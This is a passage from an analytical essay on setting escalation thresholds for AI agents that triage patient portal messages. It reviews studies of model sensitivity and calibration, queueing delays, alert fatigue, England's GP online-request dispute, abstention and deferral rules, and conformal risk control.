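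The researchers then told the models in plain language how much worse a miss was than an unnecessary referral. Telling GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times worse raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50% without increasing unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios, which could matter for a clinic that wants a ratio of 200.

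Older and smaller models may not follow such instructions. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models 768 patient records and asked them to classify each patient's diabetes risk as high or low. They varied how serious they said each kind of error was, and worded the instruction in three ways. The models responded correctly as each kind of error became more serious in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it. One of them, told that a missed diagnosis was "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", became less likely to answer "high" as X rose.

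It seems safer to ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Staff can then see, change and test the threshold, and rewording the prompt can't reverse it without anyone noticing. Calibration remains a problem whether the model or the code applies the threshold.

### Emergency nurses already lean this way

Human triage practice gives this view some support. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the audit of 5.3 million Kaiser Permanente emergency visits mentioned earlier. The researchers compared the level nurses had given each patient, from I (most urgent) to V, with the care the patient went on to receive. For example, a level III patient counted as under-triaged if they needed a ventilator, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans.

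Nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%, rating almost nine too high for every one they rated too low. Over-triage was even more common among children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), a companion audit of more than a million visits, found that nurses over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%, according to the medical news site MDedge.

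Most patients aren't critically ill, so nurses have many more chances to rate someone too high than too low. These figures therefore don't mean that nurses consider one miss as bad as nine false alarms. The audit was also done with hindsight. A nurse who sends a patient with chest pain through quickly has made a sensible decision, even if the tests find nothing and the decision is recorded as over-triage.

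Even with frequent over-triage and a low under-triage rate, the sickest patients don't always get priority. Among patients who turned out to need critical interventions, nurses put only 65.9% in the top two levels. Sax and colleagues found that nurses had assigned level IV to some patients whose strokes needed clot-dissolving drugs.

The caution also didn't protect everyone equally. Nurses under-triaged Black patients more often than White patients, but were also 4.6% more likely to over-triage them. This suggests that nurses judged Black patients' urgency less accurately, rather than simply applying a higher threshold to them, and a lower threshold alone wouldn't fix that. Patients who had recently been in intensive care had a 37% higher risk of under-triage, and those taking insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

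The audit shows how nurses triage, but not whether they strike the right balance between overtriage and undertriage, because Sax and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients. Basu thinks the 28.9% overtriage rate does real harm through unnecessary tests, bills and longer waits, but the 3.3% undertriage rate troubles him more.

### Portal studies that aimed to miss almost nothing

Two studies of patient messages give a better idea of the drawbacks of near-complete sensitivity in an inbox. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested six models on 503 messages to an epilepsy clinic in Boston. Three ran in the cloud, and three could run on the hospital's own computers, which keeps patient data inside the hospital. Five neurologists labelled every message as urgent or non-urgent.

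All five neurologists agreed on 384 messages, including 13 urgent ones. When the researchers instead used the majority's verdict, they included all 503 messages, of which 60 were urgent. The counts below are calculated from the study's reported percentages and totals.

| Model | Missed, of 13 (all agreed) | False alarms, of 371 | Missed, of 60 (majority) | False alarms, of 443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
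| GPT-5 (cloud) | 0 | 48 | 1 | 95 |
| GPT-4o (cloud) | 0 | 31 | 7 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini (cloud) | 0 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout (local) | 0 | 24 | 11 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B (local) | 0 | 54 | 15 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 4 | 8 | 26 | 23 |

Five of the six models caught all 13 messages that the neurologists unanimously considered urgent, but with so few messages, the true sensitivity could be as low as 75%. The 60 messages that a majority considered urgent are a harder test and probably a more useful one, because the neurologists disagreed on 47 of them. Escalating when in doubt should make the most difference for those 47.

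GPT-5 behaved most like an agent following that policy. It missed 6 fewer urgent messages than GPT-4o and raised 36 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. In the running example, a miss would have to be more than 265 times as bad. The threshold is much lower here partly because 12% of these messages were urgent, compared with 0.5% in the example. The instructions also defined urgency broadly, listing running out of medication and having a bad rash as urgent.

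GPT-5's 95 false alarms also look less wasteful given that one or two of the neurologists had labelled 47 of those messages urgent. A clinic that wanted a person to see anything a specialist might worry about would welcome many of these alarms.

Routine requests can involve danger. According to the supplement to *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, the majority considered 26% of prescription questions urgent, compared with 12% of general medical questions. The instruction about running out of medication probably explains much of this difference, but missing doses can be dangerous for someone with epilepsy. An agent that treated "prescription" as a sign of low urgency would have been wrong in this clinic.

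The other study also reports high sensitivity but is harder to interpret. In *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on 10,683 messages from 2,287 patients with blood cancers in Southern California. They defined "urgent" as symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours. The model had a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 84.5%.

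Those percentages come from a sample that clinicians labelled, not from all 10,683 messages. The abstract doesn't give the sample's size, but the percentages exactly fit 100 messages, if the model caught 41 of 42 urgent ones and raised 9 false alarms among the other 58. It would then have flagged 50 of the 100, which suggests that the researchers may have picked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged messages.

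If so, the sensitivity across the whole inbox could be much lower. The study's 433 urgent messages appear to be the ones the model flagged, which leaves 10,250 unflagged. At one miss per 50 unflagged messages, the model would have missed about 205 urgent messages, for a sensitivity near 63%. An estimate based on a single miss is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 99%. This reconstruction may be wrong, but it shows why a clinic should ask how researchers chose their sample before relying on a sensitivity of 97.6%.

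### When the agent has no doubt

Telling an agent to escalate when in doubt does little if it has already treated the message as routine, because its estimate of the urgency can fall below even a low threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Medicaid study and the models that sorted Indian maternal-health messages all had instructions to lean toward escalation but still missed many emergencies.

A model with good average calibration can still miss urgent cases. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a small model, Laya-421M, that judged whether patients needed immediate resuscitation. Its calibration error was only 0.025, where zero is perfect, yet it answered "no" for 85% of the patients and missed two thirds of the most severe emergencies. When most patients don't need resuscitation, a model can be right about as often as its confidence implies while missing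 most of those who do.

Yamin and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The models they tested gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time, so lowering the threshold for escalation could catch more emergencies without adding many false alarms. ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so its threshold explains only part of its misses. Physicians wrote the test cases, however, and messages from real patients are likely to be harder to rank.

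Suppose an agent reads the water-tablet message as a refill request and puts the chance of an emergency at one in 10,000. With an escalation threshold of 0.5%, the message would stay in the queue. To catch it, the clinic would have to lower the threshold to 0.01%, which means treating one missed emergency as being as bad as almost 10,000 false alarms. The agent would then probably escalate nearly every ordinary refill request too.

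## The case for escalating only what responders can handle

Flagging a message doesn't help until someone reads it, and every false alarm takes time a responder could have spent on a real emergency. Responders who keep opening harmless messages may also start to skim. Supporters of this view would therefore set the threshold so that the available staff can handle every flagged message, even if a lower threshold would flag more emergencies.

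Skimming could matter even if it made nurses miss only a few urgent messages. In the running example, setting A flags 48 of the day's 50 urgent messages and setting B flags 45. If nurses recognise every urgent message flagged under B, A finds fewer than B once they overlook more than 3 of its 48, or about 6%. Nurses open about 22 messages for each urgent one under A and five or six under B, so a lapse of that size is plausible.

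### Do false alarms make people ignore flags?

The best-known measurements come from software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies as they prescribe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the alert didn't apply to the patient.

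Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of volume more directly in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit. But the researchers found no evidence that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, the part of the fatigue argument that people most often assume is true.

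The effect on triage could be smaller, because opening flagged messages is a triage nurse's job, while a doctor who dismisses a pop-up is halfway through a prescription. The 6% above is a break-even point, not an estimate.

Flagging too many messages also does little to get urgent ones read sooner, however attentive the readers are. In the Medicaid study, Basu and colleagues found two arrangements that caught at least 80% of hazards with clinicians checking the flags. One produced 729 alerts per 1,000 messages and missed 12 of about 82 hazards. It caught about 70, while choosing 729 messages at random would have caught about 60. The other produced 878 alerts and missed 5, but when 88% of messages are flagged, an urgent message waits in almost the same line as before.

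### How quickly delays grow

Suppose a team can clear μ flags an hour and λ flags arrive each hour. A new flag has to wait for the L flags already there, on average, and then for staff to deal with it. Each takes 1/μ hours, so the mean time until staff finish with the new flag is W = (L + 1)/μ. In a stable queue, the number of flags present equals the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays, so L = λW. Substituting that into the first equation gives:

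**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

The delay therefore depends on spare capacity, which is how many more flags the team can clear than it receives. These are the results for a team that clears 50 flags an hour.

| Flags arriving per hour | Mean time until staff finish with a flag |
|---|---|
| 10.2 (setting B) | 1.5 minutes |
| 43.5 (setting A) | 9 minutes |
| 47 | 20 minutes |
| 49 | 1 hour |

Going from 43.5 to 49 flags an hour adds 13% to the workload but makes the delay more than six times as long. At 50 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing.

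The formula assumes that flags arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely around their mean, and that staff take flags in order of arrival. It also treats the team as one nurse who clears 50 flags an hour. Three nurses who each need 3.6 minutes per flag have the same capacity, and the equivalent formula for three gives about 11 minutes under A and 3.6 under B.

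The steady rate is the least realistic assumption. If half of setting A's 1,043 daily flags arrived within eight hours, the team would receive 65 an hour, 15 more than it could handle. By the end of the rush, about 120 flags would be waiting, and the last to arrive would wait almost two and a half hours. Under setting B, the same rush would bring only 15 flags an hour, and the mean time would stay below two minutes.

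A nine-minute wait is still far better than the wait for an emergency that nobody flags. Suppose a missed message waits 14.4 hours, the median reply delay at the Mayo Clinic, and harm grows in proportion to delay. Setting A is then clearly better than B, because it saves three patients a total of about 43 hours of waiting, while the other 45 wait nearly eight minutes longer each, or about 6 hours in total.

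Suppose staff absences cut the team's capacity from 50 flags an hour to 44.5. The mean time under A rises to an hour. The 45 patients lose a total of about 44 hours, while the three that only A catches gain about 40. An 11% loss of capacity therefore makes B the better setting, even if every nurse stays fully alert.

A service can also choose the mean delay it will accept and calculate how many flags it can take, using λ = μ − 1/W. A team that can clear 50 flags an hour and wants a mean delay of five minutes can take 38 an hour, or 912 a day. The threshold that produces 912 flags a day lies between those of A and B.

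### Ranking messages instead of choosing a cut-off

A service could avoid a cut-off by having the agent rank every message by estimated urgency. Staff would start at the top and work down as far as time allowed. The agent would only need to get the order right, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were better at ranking than at stating accurate probabilities.

Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, showed when this is the best policy. They model a service with two types of customer, one of which should go first. The service can't observe a customer's type, only a signal, which in most of the paper is the probability that the customer belongs to the high-priority type. If the harm from waiting grows in proportion to time, serving the highest signal first beats any scheme with a fixed number of priority classes,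 because sorting customers into classes discards information. With only two classes, for example, a message with a 40% chance of being urgent could wait behind one with a 1% chance that arrived a minute earlier.

The result depends heavily on how the harm from waiting grows. Argon and Ziya also simulated harm that grows with the square of the waiting time, so a two-hour wait is four times as bad as a one-hour wait. Serving customers with the highest signal first did poorly in these simulations, because customers with low signals can wait a very long time while others go ahead of them. Two priority classes did well, and so did a rule based on how fast the harm from each customer's wait is currently rising.

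If harm grows with the square of the waiting time, and we ignore any harm from delaying non-urgent messages, that kind of rule ranks messages by the probability of urgency multiplied by the time already waited. A message with a 1% chance of being urgent that has waited ten hours ties with one that has a 10% chance and has waited one hour. Squared harm is probably the more realistic of the two assumptions for many emergencies, since untreated heart failure or an infection can worsen faster the longer it goes on. The rule also suits casually worded messages, because a low first estimate wouldn't keep them at the bottom of the queue forever.

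In *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, Van der Zee and Theil (1961) proposed a compromise between classes and a full ranking. They added a "mixed" group for customers whose probability of being high-priority falls in a middle range. The limits of that range depend on arrival rates and service times, so a busier service would set them differently.

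Someone still has to find out which messages are urgent. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) studies services that can learn a customer's importance only through a preliminary investigation, which takes time and can be wrong. The first reading takes almost no time with software, but a nurse who checks a flag is doing a second investigation, and at some point it would be quicker to answer the messages.

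### How well models rank an inbox

The pairwise ranking study by Gatto and colleagues introduced a test set called PMR-Bench in January 2026. Of its 1,569 messages, 1,121 are from Reddit, 388 are from patients of a large American hospital, and 60 were written by experts. The hospital and expert-written messages come with the patient's diagnoses and medications.

The best model, a version of MedGemma fine-tuned for the task, picked the more urgent of two hospital messages 77% of the time. It was right for 92% of pairs at least four levels apart on the six-level urgency scale, and for 72% of pairs on the same or adjacent levels. Most mistakes therefore involved messages of similar urgency, where the order matters less. The 8% error rate on the easy pairs is more worrying, although it comes from only 51 pairs.

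Gatto and colleagues then had the models sort inboxes of about 30 messages. They compared pairwise ranking with having a model assign each message an urgency level. They scored each sorted inbox by how well it put urgent messages near the top and kept them away from the bottom.

| Model | Inbox | Urgency levels | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, no extra training | Hospital | 0.64 | 0.70 |
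| MedGemma, extra training | Hospital | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MedGemma, extra training | Expert-written | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| MedGemma, extra training | Reddit | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | Hospital | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Gatto and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is more effective and more stable. The overall results favour it after extra training, although the Reddit score for MedGemma is a tie. Without extra training, Qwen did much worse with pairs, so a clinic that asked an off-the-shelf model to compare messages could end up with a worse-sorted inbox than if it had asked for urgency levels.

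Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computing. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, while the 10,000 in the running example make about 50 million. Reusing earlier comparisons or switching to a faster sorting method would help. Gatto and colleagues also suggest re-sorting while the clinician is away.

The test probably overstates how well the models detect urgency signals buried in a message. The researchers kept only Reddit and hospital messages about symptoms that had recently begun, so they may have excluded a refill request that mentioned breathlessness in passing. A language model inferred the urgency of those messages from clinicians' replies. If a clinician overlooked the danger, the message would count as less urgent than it was. The researchers then kept only test pairs in which the replies made the difference in urgency clear.

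They also warn that a low-ranked message could stay at the bottom of the inbox, and suggest including waiting time in the ranking. Some health systems require an answer within 72 hours, whatever the urgency. A ranking doesn't show whether the top message is an emergency or just the most urgent one on a quiet evening, so a service that has to decide whether to wake an on-call doctor still needs a threshold.

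### What prioritising has achieved in use

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group has used software to prioritise patients' messages, and its wait for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5. TechTarget describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* of the software's first two years, covering more than 3 million messages from over a million patients.

The shorter wait isn't clear evidence for limiting flags to what staff can handle. The group chose to accept more false positives for high-acuity labels, even though this lowered the software's scores on conventional measures. It also set up a central messaging hub staffed by clinicians, so the 17-hour improvement could be due as much to the people reading the messages as to the software sorting them.

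Kaiser's figures from Northern California give an idea of the staff a large system needs. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research analysed 4.7 million messages from April to August 2023, and Kaiser's software marked 359,144 of them emergent. That is almost 8% of the total, or about 98 an hour around the clock. The team in the queue example would have fallen far behind on the first day.

Routing can also reduce the work that each message creates. *Clinician-Trained Artificial Intelligence for Enhanced Routing of Patient Portal Messages* (Harzand, ul Haq and colleagues, 2023) compared 469 conversations that software routed at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta with 402 that it didn't. The median time to first contact by staff was 0.2 hours for routed conversations and 1.2 hours for the others. Staff handled routed conversations a median of three times before resolving them, compared with five times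 for the others. But the study wasn't randomised, and three of the five authors worked for the vendor, Switchboard MD. The routed group also contained more refill requests and fewer urgent messages, so easier work may explain part of the difference.

Many customers often report the same fault, so support desks can also save capacity by alerting responders to it only once. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ByteDance uses for its cloud service, Volcano Engine. The agent rereads a ticket after every new message and decides whether to alert engineers, customer managers or nobody. Before sending an alert, it summarises the problem and compares the summary with those of open tickets it has already escalated. If one is similar enough, it links the two tickets instead of sending another alert.

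Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. In the researchers' labelled sample, 14.7% of escalated tickets were duplicates. Removing that share of setting A's flags would reduce them from 43.5 to 37 an hour and cut the mean time from nine minutes to under five. Merging duplicates would work well for an outage or a faulty batch of batteries. A clinic could merge repeated messages from one patient, but messages from two patients with chest pain aren't duplicates.

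Rereading a ticket helps catch danger that comes up late, since tickets averaged about 33 messages each. It also creates more chances for a false alarm. Staff gave feedback on only 472 of the escalated tickets, and about 81% of that feedback was positive. ByteDance's engineers repaired problems 39% faster after TickIt's escalations than after manual ones, but the two groups of tickets may have differed in other ways.

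TickIt's final version had 91.2% recall (sensitivity) on 160 test tickets. All of them were tickets the system had already escalated and staff had rated, so the figure doesn't measure how many serious problems the system missed among the roughly 18,000 tickets it didn't escalate.

In emergency departments, more escalation might add very little work. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of software-assisted and remote triage. Their model projected that assistance would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. At worst, that is ten false escalations per miss avoided, far below the 265 in the running example. A department with 200 visits a day would get at most two or three extra false escalations a day.

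These are projections under assumed illness rates and thresholds, not observed results. Emergency departments also see sicker people and often have their vital signs. Still, the estimates suggest that the capacity argument is strongest in large inboxes where emergencies are rare, and much weaker in a department where they are common.

### England's dispute over online requests

In England, family doctors and the government disagree about whether practices may limit incoming work. From 1 October 2025, practices had to keep their online request forms open between 8am and 6.30pm on weekdays. The forms are for non-urgent problems, medication queries and administrative requests, but patients can also enter urgent symptoms.

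The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said in *GPs in England vote to enter into dispute with the Government* (2025) that online systems can't distinguish urgent from non-urgent queries and that serious problems could go unnoticed. Officials had promised safeguards to stop patients submitting urgent requests online by mistake. The Independent reported that the union complained that neither the safeguards nor extra staff had arrived. The doctors entered a formal dispute on the day the rule took effect.

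The 2026/27 contract went further. Its changes included unlimited same-day access for patients with urgent needs and a ban on capping online requests, according to the BMA's *GP committee for England rejects Government’s ‘unsafe’ plans for unlimited same-day appointments*. In March, 99% of the roughly 17,000 doctors who voted in a BMA referendum rejected the contract, and since May the union has urged practices to take collective action. The trade publication Pulse reported that the chair of the union's GP committee wanted talks on how to reduce same-day demand once practices reach their "daily safe working limits".

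The government has responded by pointing to extra capacity. A health department spokesperson told Pulse that it had recruited 2,000 more family doctors and set aside nearly £300 million for another 1,600. *Extra £50 per patient would ‘regain’ ground lost to inflation* (Pye, 2026) reported that the union postponed further action in September to allow for talks. By December the union had judged progress insufficient, and in *Campaigning on the future of General Practice* the BMA now encourages practices to take additional actions by 7 January 2027. In updated guidance, the union tells practices to set limits based on the total work that online requests create, not just their number, according to the Workers Revolutionary Party's openly partisan *GPs to escalate fight against Labour cuts* (2026).

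Counting work fits the queue formula, because ten complicated requests can use more capacity than thirty refills. But a limit on requests is riskier than a limit on flags. An unflagged message still reaches the ordinary queue, where someone will eventually read it. If a practice closes its form at midday, nobody sees what the next patient would have written. Some patients will phone instead, but a patient who is "sure it's nothing" seems less likely to do so.

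The union's warnings describe possible harms rather than counting actual ones. Its claim that online systems can't recognise urgency is also too broad, since GPT-5 missed only 1 of the 60 urgent messages in the Boston epilepsy study. The claim may well be true of the forms that practices actually use.

### Hiring more readers and counting the misses

Critics of this view reply that organizations can choose to increase their capacity. Raising the team's capacity from 50 flags an hour to 60 would cut the mean time under setting A from nine minutes to under four. One more nurse can make a large difference when a team is almost full. Clinics can also free up time by sending routine work elsewhere, as Kaiser does with its regional teams. A platform that refers threats to the police has less control over capacity because it can't hire more officers.

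Limiting flags to fit the staff can also hide an unsafe miss rate. Under setting B, staff finish with the average flag in a minute and a half, while five emergencies a day, or about 1,800 a year, sit unflagged in the ordinary queue. Staff notice a long queue immediately, but they may never connect a hospital admission with a message the agent filed under refills. If managers then cut the team and raised the threshold to match, response times could stay short even as misses increased.

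A safer approach would be to choose the threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does, and then check whether the team can handle the resulting flags. A clinic that considers one miss as bad as 500 false alarms should prefer A to B. If it has only enough staff for B, it should report that understaffing causes three additional misses a day. The clinic may still have to use B for now, but its managers would know they were accepting those misses.

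The emergencies missed under a higher threshold are also unlikely to be random. They are the ones the agent scored lowest, and casual wording or minimisation could easily be why. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TickIt can overlook a serious problem described blandly and escalate a minor one that the customer exaggerates. If other agents behave similarly, limiting flags to what staff can handle will mostly delay help for people who understate their emergencies.

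## The case for passing uncertain messages to a person

An agent that can only escalate a message or file it as routine has to pick one even when it can't tell which is right. Supporters of abstention would let the agent leave those decisions to a person. The agent would still handle the clear cases, which make up most of the inbox.

The earlier inhaler request came from someone with chest tightness and a heavy left arm. An agent might put the chance of an emergency at 5%, because most people who ask for an inhaler just need one. A nurse would see within seconds that this patient may have a heart problem and could open the chart to check.

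The argument for passing uncertain messages to a person is strongest when a quick look is much less of a burden than a false alarm. A service could then act on small chances of danger without interrupting a doctor for each one.

### Three choices instead of two

In 1970 Chow worked out the best rule for a classifier that can decline a case. We can apply it to a screener who reads uncertain messages quickly and decides which to escalate. We count the loss from a miss as 200, from a false alarm as 1 and from each reading as 0.2. If a false alarm takes three minutes of a nurse's time, a reading takes 36 seconds. We assume for now that the screener is always right.

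With p as the probability that the message is urgent, the expected costs are:

- filing it as routine: 200 × p
- escalating it: 1 − p
- sending it to the screener: 0.2

Filing is cheaper than screening when 200p is less than 0.2, so when p is below 0.001. Escalating is cheaper than screening when 1 − p is less than 0.2, so when p is above 0.8. The rule is therefore:

**file as routine if p < 0.001, escalate if p > 0.8, and send everything between to the screener**

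Chow's original version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with the same penalty of 0.2 for declining, in which the classifier declines when the probability of the positive class is between 20% and 80%. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the upper limit stays at 80% and the lower one falls to 0.1%. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots that can carry out, question or refuse an instruction, gives a general formula for both limits that produces the same numbers.

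The agent only has to judge whether a message's probability is above or below each limit, not estimate it exactly. This is easy when the limit is 80% but hard when it is 0.1%, because the agent then has to tell a chance of one in 500 from one in 2,000. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

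### When the screener also makes mistakes

A tired screener will sometimes read an urgent message and file it. If that happens to a share m of urgent messages, screening costs 0.2 + 200 × m × p, and both limits change.

| Urgent messages the screener misses | File below | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.11% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 0.13% | 2.0% |

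The lower limit barely changes, but the upper limit drops sharply. When a miss does this much harm, the agent should directly escalate a message that has a 10% chance of being urgent, rather than have even a good screener check it first.

In the running example, setting A flags 1,043 of 10,000 daily messages, and setting B flags 244 of those 1,043. These are the total daily costs of four arrangements.

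| Arrangement | Screener never errs | Screener misses one urgent message in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything A flags | 1,395 | 1,395 |
| Escalate everything B flags | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Screen everything A flags | 609 | 1,569 |
| Escalate what B flags and screen A's other 799 | 759 | 819 |

Screening everything performs best of all the arrangements if the screener is perfect and worst if the screener is fallible. A fallible screener misses about five of the 48 emergencies that the agent had caught. The last arrangement does well either way, and I think it is the best version of this view. It needs about eight hours of reading a day, taken from the same limited staff time as everything else.

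A service therefore has to know how good its screener is, as well as its agent. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study how a model can learn this from examples of a person's decisions. If all errors are equally harmful, the model should hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model is. An unsure model should keep a case that the person would probably get wrong. For example, a billing clerk would probably overlook the browning plug in the invoice request.

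It can be a mistake to train the model first and only then decide, from estimates of how often it and the person are right, which of them should handle each case. Mozannar and Sontag describe a situation where a simple model can't learn two groups of cases at once, and the expert is excellent on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it compromises and does badly on both groups. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

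One solution is to make "defer" one more label the model can choose. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct label, and also for choosing "defer" on cases the expert got right. In a test with photographs and simulated human labellers, this raised the combined accuracy of the model and labellers from 95.1% to 96.3%.

The gain was smaller on text. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method with simulated moderators on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. When the moderator was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, their method reached 92.9% accuracy, and comparing confidence reached 92.4%.

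In the same experiment, adding a simulated human moderator could make the system less fair. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. The moderator's gap was only 3 points, but when the system chose between the two by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. The joint method didn't significantly reduce it. These gaps were in false alarms, not misses, but a triage service that hands over messages based on confidence could also treat dialects differently without anyone intending it.

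### Setting a limit on misses

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses two numbers to describe an agent that may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles itself, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. An agent can usually lower its risk by handling fewer cases, and a risk–coverage curve plots that trade-off. A service can set the highest error it will accept and let the agent handle as many cases as possible, or set the share it wants handled and minimise the error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches.

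Coverage and error rate can be badly misleading in triage if "error" means any wrong label. When the screener reads 799 messages, the agent handles the other 9,201, a coverage of 92%. It makes 201 errors on them, or 2.2%, of which 199 are false alarms and two are misses. An agent that filed everything as routine would have higher coverage and a lower error rate, but it would miss every emergency. A service should weight errors by harm or track misses separately.

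Conformal risk control limits misses directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose a threshold using held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in building the model. For triage, the steps would be:

1. Collect n held-out messages that clinicians have judged urgent.
2. For each possible filing threshold, count how many of them the agent would file as routine. Call this number k.
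3. Choose the highest threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α, the highest miss rate the service will accept.

The chance that the agent files the next urgent message as routine is then at most α on average, because the new message is as likely as any of the others to be among the lowest-scoring. The extra 1 allows for the new message being a miss.

For a limit of 2%, the agent may miss at most nine of 500 held-out urgent messages, one of 100, or none of 49. With fewer than 49, no threshold above zero can meet the limit, so a person has to read every message. If one message in 200 is urgent, a clinic would have to label about 9,800 randomly chosen messages to find 49 urgent ones.

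The method can work well when its assumptions hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of polyps in the gut, setting a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits went over the limit. *CARE* (2026) applies the same theorem to limit invented content in medical summaries.

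But a miss-rate limit doesn't make a poor agent useful. If the agent ranks messages badly, the method will meet the limit by sending nearly all of them to the screener. The word-count classifier in the Medicaid study reached its high sensitivity in much the same way.

The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across all urgent messages. Suppose 5% of urgent messages play down the danger with phrases like "I'm sure it's nothing", and the agent misses 30% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is just under 2%, so it still meets the limit.

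### Why a change in wording breaks the guarantee

The theorem requires the held-out messages and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a reasonable assumption if they all come from the same patients using the same form, but not if a clinic sets its threshold using portal messages and then starts accepting texts, where people write "chest a bit tight lol". Texts may get lower scores than portal messages that report the same facts, in which case more of them will fall below the threshold.

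Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the guarantee that allows for any kind of change, but it weakens quickly. It adds up the differences between each held-out message's distribution and the new message's, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 held-out messages, a difference of 0.002 for each raises the guaranteed limit on the miss rate to over 100%. The real miss rate could still be low, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

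They also offer a correction for when only the mix of messages changes. If texts contain more slang but a given wording is as likely to mean danger as before, the service can give slang-filled messages more weight when it sets the threshold. It can estimate those weights from unlabelled messages, which every clinic has. But weighting can't help if the held-out set contains no casually worded emergencies.

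That could easily happen, because an emergency that clinicians overlooked is labeled routine in the data. The guarantee then doesn't cover messages like it, even if the wording never changes.

Correcting the agent's probabilities beforehand doesn't avoid the problem. Derner cites research in which corrections fitted on one kind of data made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another kind. In the robot study, though, Derner fitted the decision rule on household instructions and then used it unchanged with two new kinds of robot work, with more encouraging results. On the new work, the rule's decisions had significantly lower penalties than those of three simpler methods in 9 of 18 comparisons, down from 18 of 18 on household instructions, and never had significantly higher ones.

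### Does low confidence warn of a miss?

Passing uncertain messages to a person depends on the agent being unsure about the messages it would otherwise get wrong. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested this with conversations between a triage clinician and a patient, generated by language models from real emergency-department records. Eleven models read 1,013 completed conversations and scored each of the five urgency levels.

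Zhu and colleagues took a model's highest score as its confidence. They compared its average confidence on correct answers with that on severe under-triage errors, where it put a patient recorded as level 1 or 2 into level 4 or 5. For most models with enough of these errors to compare, confidence was about as high on the errors as on correct answers, or higher. A screener who relied on those models' confidence scores to identify doubtful cases would have missed many of the most dangerous errors.

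GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident, on average, when they made severe errors. They were also the two best models in the study at telling the urgency levels apart, so low confidence may become a more useful warning as models improve. But some severe errors may still come with high confidence. Both models also under-triaged often, in 37% and 41% of cases, although many of those errors were by a single level.

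To apply Chow's rule, a service should also add up the scores for all the urgent levels and compare that total, rather than the confidence in the top answer, with the limits. A model that gives 70% to level 4 and 30% to level 2 looks fairly confident that the patient can wait, but it has put the chance of a serious problem at 30%. Using the total might have sent some of the confident errors in Zhu and colleagues' study to a screener.

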